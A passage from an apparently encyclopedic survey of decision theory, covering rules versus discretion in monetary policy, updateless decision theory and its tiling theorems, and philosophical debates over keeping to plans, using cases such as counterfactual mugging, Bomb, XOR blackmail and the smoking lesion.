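| | Public expects 0% | Public expects 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank chooses 0% | 0 | 18 |
| Bank chooses 3% | −9 | 9 |

By the time the bank acts, wages reflect the public's expectation and e is fixed. The loss equals (i − 3)² + 6e − 9, which is lowest at i = 3 whatever e is. A bank that decides on the spot, which economists call discretion, will therefore choose 3%. The public can work this out, so it expects 3%. Nobody is surprised, employment doesn't rise, and the bank has a loss of 9.

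If a binding rule commits the bank to 0%, the public expects 0% and the loss is 0. No policy that the public foresees can do better, because its loss is i². The rule has to be binding because, once people expect 0%, the bank could turn its loss of 0 into a gain of 9 by choosing 3%. Anyone who knows this will not believe a mere announcement. As in Newcomb's problem, one option is better by a fixed amount in each column of the table, but those who are known to take it do worse.

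The bank observes the public's expectation and decides only once. Given that expectation, the loss depends only on what the bank does next, so the separate branches condition holds. The fixed chances condition fails because the expectation depends on the bank's policy. A bank with a rule of 0% will observe an expectation of 0%, while one that uses its discretion will observe 3%.

The best plan and the best later act can differ even if the public predicts the bank imperfectly. People can make large forecasting mistakes, and as long as the mistakes average out to zero, the comparison between rule and discretion is unchanged. The plan and the act can also differ when forecasts are biased. Suppose half the public pays attention to the bank's policy, and the other half expects some fixed figure regardless. The best policy is then inflation of 1.5%, half of the 3% the bank would choose on the spot.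 If a share k of the public pays attention, the best policy is inflation of 3 × (1 − k)%, so the plan and the act agree only when k is zero and nobody anticipates what the bank will do.

### Three kinds of failure

The cases differ in which part of the proof of the agreement result they disrupt. In the table, x stands for an observation.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
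| Prediction of the policy | The probability of x changes with the policy | Inflation |
| Payoffs that cross branches | The payoff after x depends on acts the policy assigns to other observations | Counterfactual mugging |
| Imperfect memory | The agent acts on x more than once, or has forgotten something by the time she acts | Absent-minded driver |

Omega predicts policies as well, so prediction alone doesn't distinguish the mugging from the inflation case. The relevant difference is whether the prediction affects what the agent observes or what she receives, though it can affect both. If Omega asked for money only from people it expected to pay, it would never ask refusers, and fixed chances would fail along with separate branches. Fixed chances also fail in Newcomb's problem if the agent may look inside the opaque box before she chooses, since one-boxers will usually find it full and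 two-boxers empty.

Piccione and Rubinstein also give an example of forgetting without a repeated decision, presented here with simpler numbers. In the morning, a woman learns whether a parcel is in the left or the right locker, with equal chances. She can then sell her claim to it for 2, but only if it is in the left locker. If she keeps the claim, she may open one locker in the evening, and she gets 3 if the parcel is there. By then she will have forgotten which locker it is in.

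Her best plan is to sell if the parcel is on the left, to keep the claim if it is on the right, and to open the right-hand locker in the evening. This is worth 2.5 on average. If she then learns that the parcel is on the left, she would rather keep the claim and open the left-hand locker, which would get her 3 instead of 2. She can do this only if she can control in the morning what she does in the evening. If she can't, she will follow the plan and open the wrong locker, so she should sell. Forgetting the facts doesn't always rule out such control. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an officer in the field who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still send word to open fire. Similarly, the woman might forget where the parcel is and still remember which locker she decided to open.

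## Updateless decision theory and the dispute over keeping to the plan

In the counterfactual mugging, the best advance policy is to hand over the $10, but someone who chooses on the spot keeps it. Updateless decision theory (UDT) favours handing it over because it still judges options by the prior after the coin has landed. Its two main versions differ in whether the agent ranks single acts or whole policies.

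### Two versions of the theory

Wei Dai's original proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), describes a decision-maker as a computer program, S. It receives a string X, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. Dai treats the universe as another program that runs S somewhere inside it. Since S doesn't know which universe it is in, it works with a list of these world programs. For each possible Y, it works out what would happen in each world program if it returned Y on input X. It then picks the Y with the highest expected utility over the list.

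S never uses the contents of X to rule out a world program. It doesn't need to, because a program that its response to X can't affect doesn't change how the possible responses compare.

In one of Dai's examples, choosing a policy in advance gives the same answers as updating after every draw. An urn holds 5 red and 5 white balls, and someone draws them out one at a time. Before each draw, a program states a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those still in the urn, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. The conditions for agreement hold because the draws don't depend on what the program says and each answer affects only its own score.

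Demski and colleagues write Dai's rule, now known as UDT 1.0, as a formula. Here π* is the policy the agent actually follows, and E(U | ...) is expected utility under the prior, conditional on what comes after the bar:

UDT 1.0: on observing x, do the act a with the highest E(U | π*(x) = a)

The agent can read "π*(x) = a" as "I do a when I see x". An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) maximises almost the same quantity, but also conditions on having seen x. UDT 1.0 drops the observation, as the LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* puts it. In the mugging, the expected utility under the prior is $45 for "I pay when I see heads" and $0 for "I refuse when I see heads", so the agent pays.

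In February 2010 Dai changed the rule so that it optimises the whole policy together:

UDT 1.1: find the policy π with the highest E(U | π* = π), and on observing x do π(x)

This is policy choice with the "if" read evidentially. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, notes that the agent can do the entire calculation before it receives any input. If it remembers the policy it chose, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

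### The two buttons

Demski and colleagues use a choice between a red and a green button to show why Dai changed the rule. An experimenter explains the payoffs to the agent and asks it to press a button. He then erases its memory of the press, but not of the payoffs. He tells it that this is the second time he is asking and has it press again. The agent gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if red both times, and nothing otherwise.

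To apply UDT 1.0, the agent needs a probability for what it does on the other occasion. Suppose it gives 80% to the other press being red, whichever button it presses now:

Red: 0.8 × $5 = $4

Green: 0.2 × $10 = $2

It presses red. On the other occasion it makes the same calculation and presses red again, so it leaves with $5. UDT 1.1 compares the four policies directly. Pressing green twice is worth $10, pressing red twice is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent presses green both times.

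If the agent assigns a probability above 2/3 to the other press being red, red is the better act, so its pessimism about itself is self-fulfilling. UDT 1.0 would avoid this mistake if the two requests looked identical, because a single response would then settle both presses. It fails here because the experimenter announces the second request, which makes it a different observation, and UDT 1.0 evaluates changes to only one response at a time.

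The agent could also escape by reasoning that whatever leads it to press one colour now will lead it to press the same colour the other time. Red would then be worth $5 and green $10. But this reasoning doesn't work in general. Suppose someone copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and has each choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will match it, both options are worth nothing. If it assumes that copy 2 will do the opposite, both are worth $10, so it may as well choose A, and copy 2 may as well choose A for the same reason. Under UDT 1.1, "copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B" ties for best with "copy 1 takes B and copy 2 takes A". If both copies break the tie in the same way, each gets $10.

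The problem can also arise without copies or memory loss. In the LessWrong entry's example, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. He also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and he pays nothing if the two choices differ. If an agent that follows UDT 1.0 is 80% sure that it would have taken the $10 after the other result, it values the $10 at $8 and the $20 at $4, so it takes the $10.

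### The argument from self-consistency

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if she won't keep to the plan that she would choose in advance. Economists often describe people this way. For example, someone may like $100 in a week as much as $200 in two weeks, but prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. If she plans a year ahead to wait for the $200, she may no longer want to wait when the $100 is close. This inconsistency comes from the way she discounts the future, and a different discount rule would remove it.

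Agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) or EDT can be inconsistent even if they don't discount the future. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation of her. If asked before the scan, a CDT agent will commit to paying, because her commitment will affect the simulation. After the scan it no longer can, so she refuses, even if she hasn't yet heard how the coin landed. An EDT agent who believes her choice is correlated with the simulation's will keep agreeing to pay until she learns that the coin landed heads. At some earlier time, each of them would have paid up to $45 for a device that forced her to hand over the $10. A UDT agent doesn't need the device, because she will hand over the money anyway.

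The argument for UDT can then be stated in three steps:

1. If a decision theory leads its own followers to replace it, in a problem that rewards and punishes nothing but behaviour, the theory is defective.
2. CDT and EDT do this in the counterfactual mugging.
3. UDT 1.1 never does it.

Step 1 needs the restriction to behaviour because anyone can create a problem for any theory by offering its followers a million dollars to give it up. Step 3 is a mathematical claim. Demski and colleagues published a proof in 2025, which they describe as the first such proof for UDT that they know of.

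### The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1

A property of an agent tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it over time. Showing that following UDT 1.1 tiles requires comparing agents that modify themselves with agents that don't.

Suppose a robot can use a soldering iron on its own circuits so that it will press green tomorrow. A second robot only pretends to use the iron, though no onlooker could tell the difference, and it presses green tomorrow because that was its policy all along. The proof makes the same swap throughout a policy π that includes self-modification. It replaces each self-modifying act with a lookalike that modifies nothing, and each response that the modification would have altered with the response it would have installed, until no self-modification is left. The result, called the effective policy and written eff(π), produces the same outward behaviour as π.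 Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends and always gives a single result.

They also assume Policy Fairness: if two policies have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility. A world that penalises robots for walking east can satisfy this, since a robot can walk another way. A world that penalises a robot for having rewired itself, when its pretending twin goes free, can't. The proof takes only a few lines:

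1. Let π be any policy that includes self-modification.
2. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, there is nothing in it to replace, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. Every self-modifying policy is therefore matched by an equally good policy without self-modification, and none can beat all the policies that leave the agent as it is.

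An agent that follows UDT 1.1 considers every policy, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent. The proof uses the agent's own expected utilities, so the theorem also holds for an agent with an absurd prior, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent's policy will turn out well.

Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* counts a problem as fair to updateless agents if the payoff depends on how the agent would behave given any input at all. For agents that update, a problem is fair only if the payoff depends on their behaviour given the inputs they actually received. The counterfactual mugging is fair only by the first, wider standard. A supporter of CDT can therefore accept step 1 of the argument, insist on the narrower standard, and deny that the mugging counts against CDT.

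The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT). Like UDT, FDT does not let an observation settle what is relevant to the choice. Schwarz points out that supporters of CDT can call even Newcomb's problem unfair, because the agent's winnings depend on the contents of a box that she can't influence. He finds no standard of fairness, independent of the theories in dispute, by which FDT always comes out ahead. His point applies equally to step 1, which will persuade only people who already think a rational agent is accountable for what she would have done in other circumstances.

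### A later self to trust

Demski and colleagues have a different complaint about their theorem. Tiling is supposed to explain how an agent can trust its later self, but under UDT 1.1 a single maximisation fixes every response at once, so there is no separate later decision to trust. Even if the agent repeats the calculation at each decision, it does no significant reasoning about other versions of itself. They add that a powerful agent couldn't feasibly be built this way, since it would have to think afresh in new situations. They accept a requirement that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the Vingean Principle, which says that a tiling result should allow for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do and must trust it based on more general facts about how it decides.

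UDT 1.0 fits this requirement better because the agent settles one response while remaining unsure about the others. However, it doesn't always tile. Suppose that on the first occasion in the two-button problem, the agent could press green and also rewire itself to press green next time. That would be worth $10, while pressing red would be worth $4, so the agent would rewire itself.

Any theorem for UDT 1.0 must therefore rule out cases of this kind. In their first attempt, Demski and colleagues assume Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination. Policy Coordination says that if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then the agent must rate each act in that policy, taken singly, at least as highly as the act it would perform. The two-button agent violates this because green twice is better than red twice, but it values a single green press at $2 and a single red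 press at $4. Given Policy Coordination, the proof is short. The effective version of the agent's policy is equally good overall, so each of its acts is at least as good as any self-modification. But the agent then trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its decisions are well coordinated, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

Their second attempt gives the agent something to reason about. It assumes that a self-modification can alter only one response, which must be to a different observation, and that it can't install a further self-modification. Let the agent consider an act today that would install a response r for tomorrow. The proof compares a series of values, none of which is lower than the one before:

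1. Modifying itself is worth exactly as much as performing the harmless lookalike would be, given that the agent does r tomorrow anyway. (*Fine-Grained Fairness*)
2. This is worth no more than the best available combination of an unmodified act today and a response tomorrow, by the definition of "best".
3. The best combination is worth no more than doing the best act today and leaving it to a maximisation to pick tomorrow's half. (*Faith in Joint Argmax*)
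4. The agent is certain that this maximisation would pick the response that its later self will rank highest when it considers that response alone. (*Action Coordination*)
5. The agent is certain that its later self will do whatever it ranks highest. (*Knowledge of Decision Procedure*)

Modifying itself is therefore worth no more to the agent than the best ordinary act today. The agent doesn't need to know what it will do tomorrow, only that UDT 1.0 will select it. In the two-button problem, the argument fails at the fourth step because the later self ranks red highest when it considers only its own press, although the best combination of presses includes green.

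Demski and colleagues think that the limits on self-modification are severe and that some could be relaxed. They are more worried about Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires the agent to estimate the value of the maximisation's result at least as highly as if it knew which response would be picked, even when it doesn't know. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concede that it comes close to violating the Vingean Principle. The proof also requires an agent that can assign probabilities to its own probability assignments. A realistic theorem would have to deal with agents that haven't yet worked out the consequences of what they know. UDT 2, a later version of the theory, is also meant to do this.

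### The older debate about dispositions

Philosophers were arguing about whether to keep to a plan well before 2009, mostly using cases about promises and threats. In one of Derek Parfit's examples, which Barnett retells, a woman's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver could take her home. She has no money with her, but she promises him a large reward when they get there. She can't lie convincingly, so he will be able to tell whether she intends to pay. If she is someone who would refuse to pay once she was safe, he will leave her there.

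The case for paying him when she gets home has three premises:

1. In the desert, it is rational for her to become disposed to pay.
2. When she gets home, she has learned nothing that she hadn't allowed for when she made the promise.
3. If it was rational to acquire a disposition, and nothing unforeseen has happened since, then it is rational to act on it.

In the story, nothing unexpected happens on the trip home. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that she should become disposed to pay if she can, but they disagree about whether the rationality of that disposition makes the act of paying rational too.

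In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argues that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. A straightforward maximiser, in his terms, does whatever is best for him at each moment. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating. If others can tell the two apart reasonably well, they will make agreements with her and avoid him, so she does better over her life. Gauthier concludes that her disposition is the rational one, and therefore that she acts rationally when she keeps an agreement she could gain by breaking.

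Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion in 1990 by thinking about plans. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will want to do later and plans around it, as if she were dealing with another person. In the desert she foresees that she won't pay, so she can't sincerely promise to, and she can get home only if she finds a way to force herself to pay. A "resolute" chooser resolves to pay and then pays because of her resolution. McClennen argues on practical grounds that the resolute chooser does better by the standards the two women share, because she gets home and doesn't have to spend anything on binding herself.

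Christopher Meacham's proposal of 2010 is closer to UDT. He thinks it a regrettable feature of a decision theory if its followers would act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act, given the chance. A theory without this feature is what he calls cohesive. His own version tells the agent to choose a strategy that covers every decision problem she could face, and to evaluate it by her initial credences, which are the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence whatsoever. If she isn't sure what these are, she averages over the candidates:

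Value of π = Σ P(C) × [Σ C(o if π) × U(o)]

Here C ranges over the possible sets of initial credences, P(C) is how likely she thinks each is, and C(o if π) is the probability of outcome o under strategy π according to C. Barnett objects that Meacham says little about why a rational agent should return to these credences. Someone who reasons about Newcomb's problem as though the prediction had not yet been made is reasoning from an earlier point in time, and she doesn't need to discard all her evidence to do so.

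Meacham's demand goes beyond McClennen's. The woman in the desert makes a promise and forms a resolution, and a person plausibly has reason to do what she resolved to do. An agent who meets Omega after the coin has landed has made no such resolution, yet Meacham's proposal and UDT both require her to act on a commitment she only would have made beforehand.

Parfit, James Joyce, and Frank Arntzenius with his co-authors Adam Elga and John Hawthorne take the other side. In Parfit's best-known example, an armed robber breaks into a man's house, orders him to open his safe, and threatens to shoot his children one by one. If the man hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family so that nobody can give the police the number of the robber's car. If he refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he means it. The man therefore takes a drug that makes him temporarily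 irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber's best option is to flee. Parfit holds that taking the drug was rational but that what the man does under its influence is not. If so, it can be rational to make oneself irrational, and the third premise is false.

Barnett agrees about the drug but disputes the description of what follows, arguing that everything the man does under its influence, including failing to write down the robber's number, is part of the plan that goes best for him. Someone who chooses by policy wouldn't write down the number even if he had survived without taking the drug. He would still need the drug in the actual case, because the robber can't read his policy and wouldn't believe anything less drastic.

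Joyce's defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem can be extended to the desert case. An agent who follows CDT may well wish she had a one-boxer's options, but acting like a one-boxer won't give them to her. Likewise, the woman got out of the desert because she was disposed to pay, but paying the driver now does nothing more for her.

According to Barnett, Meacham reads Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne as supporting a more general defence, on which the fault lies with the agents' inability and not with the theory if the theory gives bad results only for agents who cannot bind themselves. On this view the woman in the desert is unlucky, like someone without a spare tyre. Barnett replies that an agent who chooses by policy gets home without any special power to bind herself. But his reply assumes that she will pay once she is home and that paying will then be rational, which the other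 side denies.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls a plan choosable if it would be rational to select it from a list of all the possible plans, and implementable if it would be rational to do what the plan requires at every point along the way. Dynamic consistency requires that a plan is choosable if and only if it is implementable. Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham argue that if a plan is choosable, it is implementable, at least for the plans they discuss. Parfit and Joyce think that "promise, get home and pay" is a counterexample.

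### The gym membership

Barnett tests a related premise, that people should act as they would have committed themselves to act, with an example he developed from a suggestion by Hilary Greaves. On 1 January, a woman is wondering whether to join a gym for the year. Membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to her. Last year the gym offered a $100 discount to anyone who filled in a form saying they intended to join. She can't remember whether she did, and she puts the probability that she did at p.

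If she did, joining gains her $50, and if she didn't, it loses her $50. Not joining is worth 0 in either case. So joining has an expected value of

p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50

and she should join only if p is at least one half. At p = 0.3, for example, she would lose $20 on average. Yet the best plan last year was to fill in the form and then join. If she had to behave as though she had committed herself to that plan, she would join even if she were nearly certain that she had never sent the form.

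The premise therefore can't mean that an agent should carry out the last step of the best plan whether or not she took the earlier ones. Barnett argues that policy choice doesn't require this. The woman is deciding only whether to join, so her options are the policy of joining and the policy of not joining, and p is the same under both. This gives the same answer as CDT. A critic might object that Barnett chose the list of policies to suit himself and should have included "fill in the form and join" as a single policy. Barnett replies that if her present choice of policy settled whether she had filled in the form, she couldn't be unsure about it. The example stipulates that she is unsure, so what she did last year can't be part of the policy she is choosing now.

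Planning ahead gives the same result if the planner allows for her own lapses. Suppose that last December the woman had decided to send the form, but knew that she would remember to do so only with probability p and would have no record of whether she had. She would then also have valued "join in January" at $100p − $50. The policy she would have wanted to commit to already accounts for her forgetfulness, so there is no conflict.

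The gym also differs from Omega in that it gives the discount only to people who sent a form, and someone who didn't send one can't change that in January. Omega requires no form or promise and responds only to what the agent would do when asked. An agent who has never thought about such a deal can still be someone who would pay. The example refutes a careless statement of the premise, but it does not weaken the case for paying Omega.

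### A bomb and a one-dollar blackmailer

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the most direct attack on the premise in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her should take the act that brings her the most. Because she faces no uncertainty, she doesn't need expected utility or any theory of it.

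His test case is called Bomb. As the post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* retells it, an agent must take one of two open boxes. She can see a live bomb in the left one, and taking the right one costs her $100. A predictor put the bomb there if it expected her to choose Right on seeing a bomb, and left the box empty if it expected her to choose Left. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her actions again. MacAskill points out that CDT and EDT both recommend Right, while FDT recommends Left, even though she knows that taking the left box means burning to death.

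An agent who follows UDT takes Left too. Under the prior, someone with the policy of choosing Left on seeing a bomb will face one only if the predictor errs. She has one chance in a trillion trillion of dying, and otherwise she pays nothing. Someone with the policy of choosing Right is almost certain to lose $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless the agent regards her death as worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. People accept far greater risks when they drive across town to save money. But this calculation compares policies before anyone has seen the bomb, and MacAskill is asking about someone who has already seen it.

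A defender of updateless choice can reply that Guaranteed Payoffs assumes what is in dispute. If an act should be judged by its value under the prior, then choosing Right is the mistake. The principle also rules out conduct that many people find sensible. Suppose a reliable predictor offers a woman a bet on a fair coin, in which she wins $2 or loses $1. The predictor will pay her only if it predicts that she would pay after losing, and nothing else depends on what she does. If she would pay after losing, the bet is worth $0.50 to her on average. But once she has lost, she is certain that paying will cost her $1 and gain her nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should back out. If the predictor knows that she accepts the principle, it won't pay her when she wins.

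Another reply to Bomb is that the agent may herself be the predictor's simulation, as Neal argued about Newcomb's problem. If she is, and the simulation also sees a bomb, her choice of Left would help to keep the real box empty. The LessWrong entry notes that the same thought can lead agents who follow CDT or EDT to agree with UDT about the counterfactual mugging. The reply works only if she cares what happens to the person outside the simulation and the predictor works by simulating her.

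Schwarz gives a less exotic example. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in a similar position again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer one of your options.

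The example works only if the blackmailer is very reliable. Suppose that ruin would cost you $1 million and that he approaches everyone who would pay. The policy of paying then costs $1. If he mistakenly approaches refusers with probability e, the policy of refusing costs e × $1 million on average, which is less than $1 only if e is below one in a million. If he makes mistakes more often than that, UDT also recommends paying. When the two sides disagree, the person who refuses and is ruined is therefore one of a tiny minority of those who share her policy.

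How much this should comfort her depends on how we score a decision theory. Among people already facing blackmail, those who follow CDT do better, but over whole lives those who refuse may do better, because they face blackmail less often. One reader of Schwarz's post argued for comparing whole lives, because the situations in which CDT does better are either impossible or less likely than those in which FDT does. Schwarz accepted that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a theory should be tested by its results over a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agent came to face them. He admits that he can't prove this to someone who disagrees, and that neither side can establish its verdict about the $1 from neutral premises.

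Schwarz also suggests changing what the agent wants, so that it gets the benefits of refusing without giving up CDT. A person with enough pride would rather see the blackmailer exposed, even if it ruined her. Refusing is then her best act, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. For a world like ours, Schwarz would design an agent that follows CDT and cares about what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise.

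Pride, though, is less sensitive to circumstances than a policy. Suppose the blackmailer chooses his victims at random, regardless of what they are likely to do. Refusing then doesn't reduce the chance of being approached, so an agent who chooses by policy pays the $1, while a proud person still refuses and is ruined.

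## What the value of a policy depends on

To decide whether to refuse a blackmailer, an agent who chooses by policy has to know whether her policy makes any difference to the chance that he approaches her. Her prior gives her probabilities for how the world is, but it doesn't settle what would be true if she had a different policy. Causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) disagree about that, just as they do about acts.

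### Three readings of "if my policy were this one"

The theories differ in what they put in place of P(o if π) in the formula for a policy's expected utility:

Evidential: P(o | π)

Causal: P(o | do(π))

Functional: P(o | do(F = π))

The first two readings apply to policies as they do to acts. In the first, the agent treats her policy as evidence about herself. In the second, she sets it from outside, which changes only its causal effects. The functional reading needs a graph with an extra node, F, for the output of her decision function. Arrows run from F to her act and to every other computation of the same function, such as a predictor's simulation of her, so setting F changes all of them together.

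In Barnett's simplified formula for functional decision theory (FDT), the function's output, F, is a single act. Letting F be a whole policy turns FDT into a graphical form of updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares never define exactly what depends on F, but Barnett reconstructs three kinds of link from their explanations. One event may cause another, a fact may follow logically from the function's output, or the output may fix what the agent physically does. The functional reading therefore counts every causal link and some logical ones, while the evidential reading counts any correlation. Barnett rejects FDT because supposing that a function returned a different output from its actual one means supposing a contradiction.

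For the clinic with its medical test, all three readings give the same numbers, because the clinic's policy affects patients only through the treatment they get, and the clinic learns nothing else about them from its policy. The readings differ in four well-known cases.

### XOR blackmail

A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She puts the chance at 1%. A psychologist who is honest and never mispredicts finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or she will pay. (Logicians call this condition XOR.) The letter explains all of this.

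Once she has the letter, an agent who follows EDT reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, and if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. So she pays, although paying does nothing to termites. Before any letter comes, the expected losses of the two policies are:

Pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

An agent who applies EDT to policies has no reason to think that people who would pay have sounder houses, so she uses the same 1% for both policies and refuses. The EDT agent who paid went wrong by updating on the letter, whose probability depends on her policy. The letter reaches 99% of people who would pay and 1% of people who would refuse, so the fixed-chances condition fails. Being willing to pay makes the letter good news instead of bad news, but it doesn't change the state of anyone's house.

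In an earlier, higher-stakes version by Soares and Fallenstein, a program that trades shares estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a blackmailer demands $100 million. A policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average, and a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million. Soares and Fallenstein designed the case to get round a defence of EDT by the philosopher Ellery Eells, who argued that agents with enough self-knowledge stop treating their acts as evidence about things they can't affect. Self-knowledge doesn't help here, because the blackmailer's rule for sending the message links refusal to the scandal however well the agent knows its own inclinations.

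An agent who follows CDT refuses both before and after the letter arrives, since paying costs her $1,000 whether or not she has termites. The evidential agent who compares policies also refuses, but only because termites and policies are independent under her prior. Suppose she thought that people who refuse such demands are a little more likely to neglect their houses, and put their risk of termites at 1.1% instead of 1%. Refusing would then cost $11,000 on average, and she would pay.

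### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion case, a correlation of this kind is part of the story, because the defect that causes cancer also inclines people to smoke. Everitt and colleagues prefer a version about a parasite, since everybody now knows that smoking does cause cancer. Half of all people have the parasite, and being ill from it costs them 10. Someone hands the agent a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. Of infected people 80% pet the kitten, and of healthy people 20% do. The agent observes nothing relevant before she chooses, so her policies are simply "pet" and "don't pet":

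| | Pet | Don't pet |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 |
| Causal | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help the evidential agent, because the parasite influences which policy she has. She still gives up a harmless pleasure because people with that policy are probably healthy. She needs a causal model, in which the parasite influences her policy but not the reverse. The functional and causal readings give the same answer here, because the parasite doesn't compute her decision function.

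The result depends on how the parasite works. Suppose it only makes the urge to pet kittens more common, so that 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people feel it, and does not affect how they respond to it. The urge is then an observation, and the policy is the agent's response to it. Always petting is worth −4, petting only when she feels the urge is worth −4.5, and never petting is worth −5. Evidential and causal agents calculate the same values, because infection is no longer correlated with the choice of policy. So policy-level EDT can handle a common cause that acts through what the agent observes, but not one that acts on the policy itself.

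Causal theories that let the agent choose her policy also have trouble drawing that boundary. If the lesion counted as part of her policy, she would be treating her own health as something she could choose. Barnett thinks that intuitively the lesion only influences the policy, but he admits that where to draw the line in general looks "worryingly arbitrary".

The causal reading also needs information that the probabilities don't contain. Everitt and colleagues show that any model with a hidden state, such as the infection, can be rewritten to treat that state as ordinary chance without changing the probability of any act or observation. An EDT agent's choices stay the same, but a CDT agent's may change because she no longer has a hidden state to hold fixed. The version of EDT that treats only the next act as evidence now makes the same choice as CDT. The modeller therefore has to decide what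 belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for doing so.

### Several decisions in a row

Everitt and colleagues built their models for agents that act, observe, and act again. Let h be the history so far, a the act that policy π assigns to it, and e the next observation. The value of following π from h onward is

V(h) = Σ P(e if π, given h) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

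where u(e) is the utility of the observation, and the last term is the value of carrying on from there. Their two versions of EDT and single version of CDT read the probability in these ways:

Action-evidential: P(e | h, a)

Policy-evidential: P(e | h, everything π prescribes from now on)

Causal: P(e | h, do(a))

They also tried a policy-causal version, which intervenes on all future acts, and proved that it gives the same probabilities as intervening on only the next act. This is because an intervention on a later act isn't evidence about anything earlier and affects only what comes after it.

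The two evidential theories recommend different choices if the agent with the kitten can first see a doctor, who cures any infection for a fee of 4. Without the doctor, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected one has an 80% chance of falling ill before meeting any. Neither kind of evidential agent would pet the kitten. The action-evidential agent treats this as evidence of good health only when the kitten arrives. Beforehand, it puts its overall chance of illness at about 43%, for an expected loss of 4.3, so it pays the doctor. The policy-evidential agent treats its policy of leaving a kitten alone as evidence of good health from the start. This lowers its estimate to about 35% and its expected loss to 3.5, so it doesn't pay. A causal agent keeps the chance of infection at 50%. It values skipping the doctor at −4.4, including the pleasure of petting, so it pays.

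Treating one's whole future policy as evidence can therefore make things worse. The policy-evidential agent decides against treatment because it considers a kitten that it may never meet.

Under each of these theories, the agent updates on the history before evaluating the rest of the policy, so none of them is policy choice in the full sense. The difference matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. An evidential agent who looks will take both boxes, since she then knows what is in them. Because she foresees this, she prefers not to look and takes only the opaque box, for an expected $990,000. On the policy-evidential theory, looking and then taking only the opaque box whatever it contains is also worth $990,000, but Everitt and colleagues rule that policy out because she wouldn't carry it out. An agent who chose that policy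 under the prior and kept to it could look into the box without losing anything.

### Newcomb's problem and the time of the choice

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, where nobody can look inside the opaque box before choosing, the evidential reading gives each policy the same value as the corresponding act, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. These values are the same whether the agent chooses before or after the prediction. If the predictor works by running the agent's decision function, the functional reading also favours one-boxing at either time.

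On the causal reading, a policy's value depends on when the agent chooses it. If she chooses before the predictor examines her, her policy affects the prediction, and the values are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. If she chooses afterwards, nothing she can choose affects the prediction, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, just as it is when she compares acts.

Even an early choice only helps if the agent will keep to it. Everitt and colleagues let the agent pay $300,000 to sign a contract that obliges her to pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Under the contract, one-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box, so a CDT agent will do it and the predictor will foresee it. If she gets the offer before the prediction, she signs, because she expects $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 from taking both boxes without it, if she starts with even odds that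 the opaque box is full. After the prediction she wouldn't sign at any price, because signing could no longer affect what is in the box. An EDT agent never signs, since she expects to take one box anyway.

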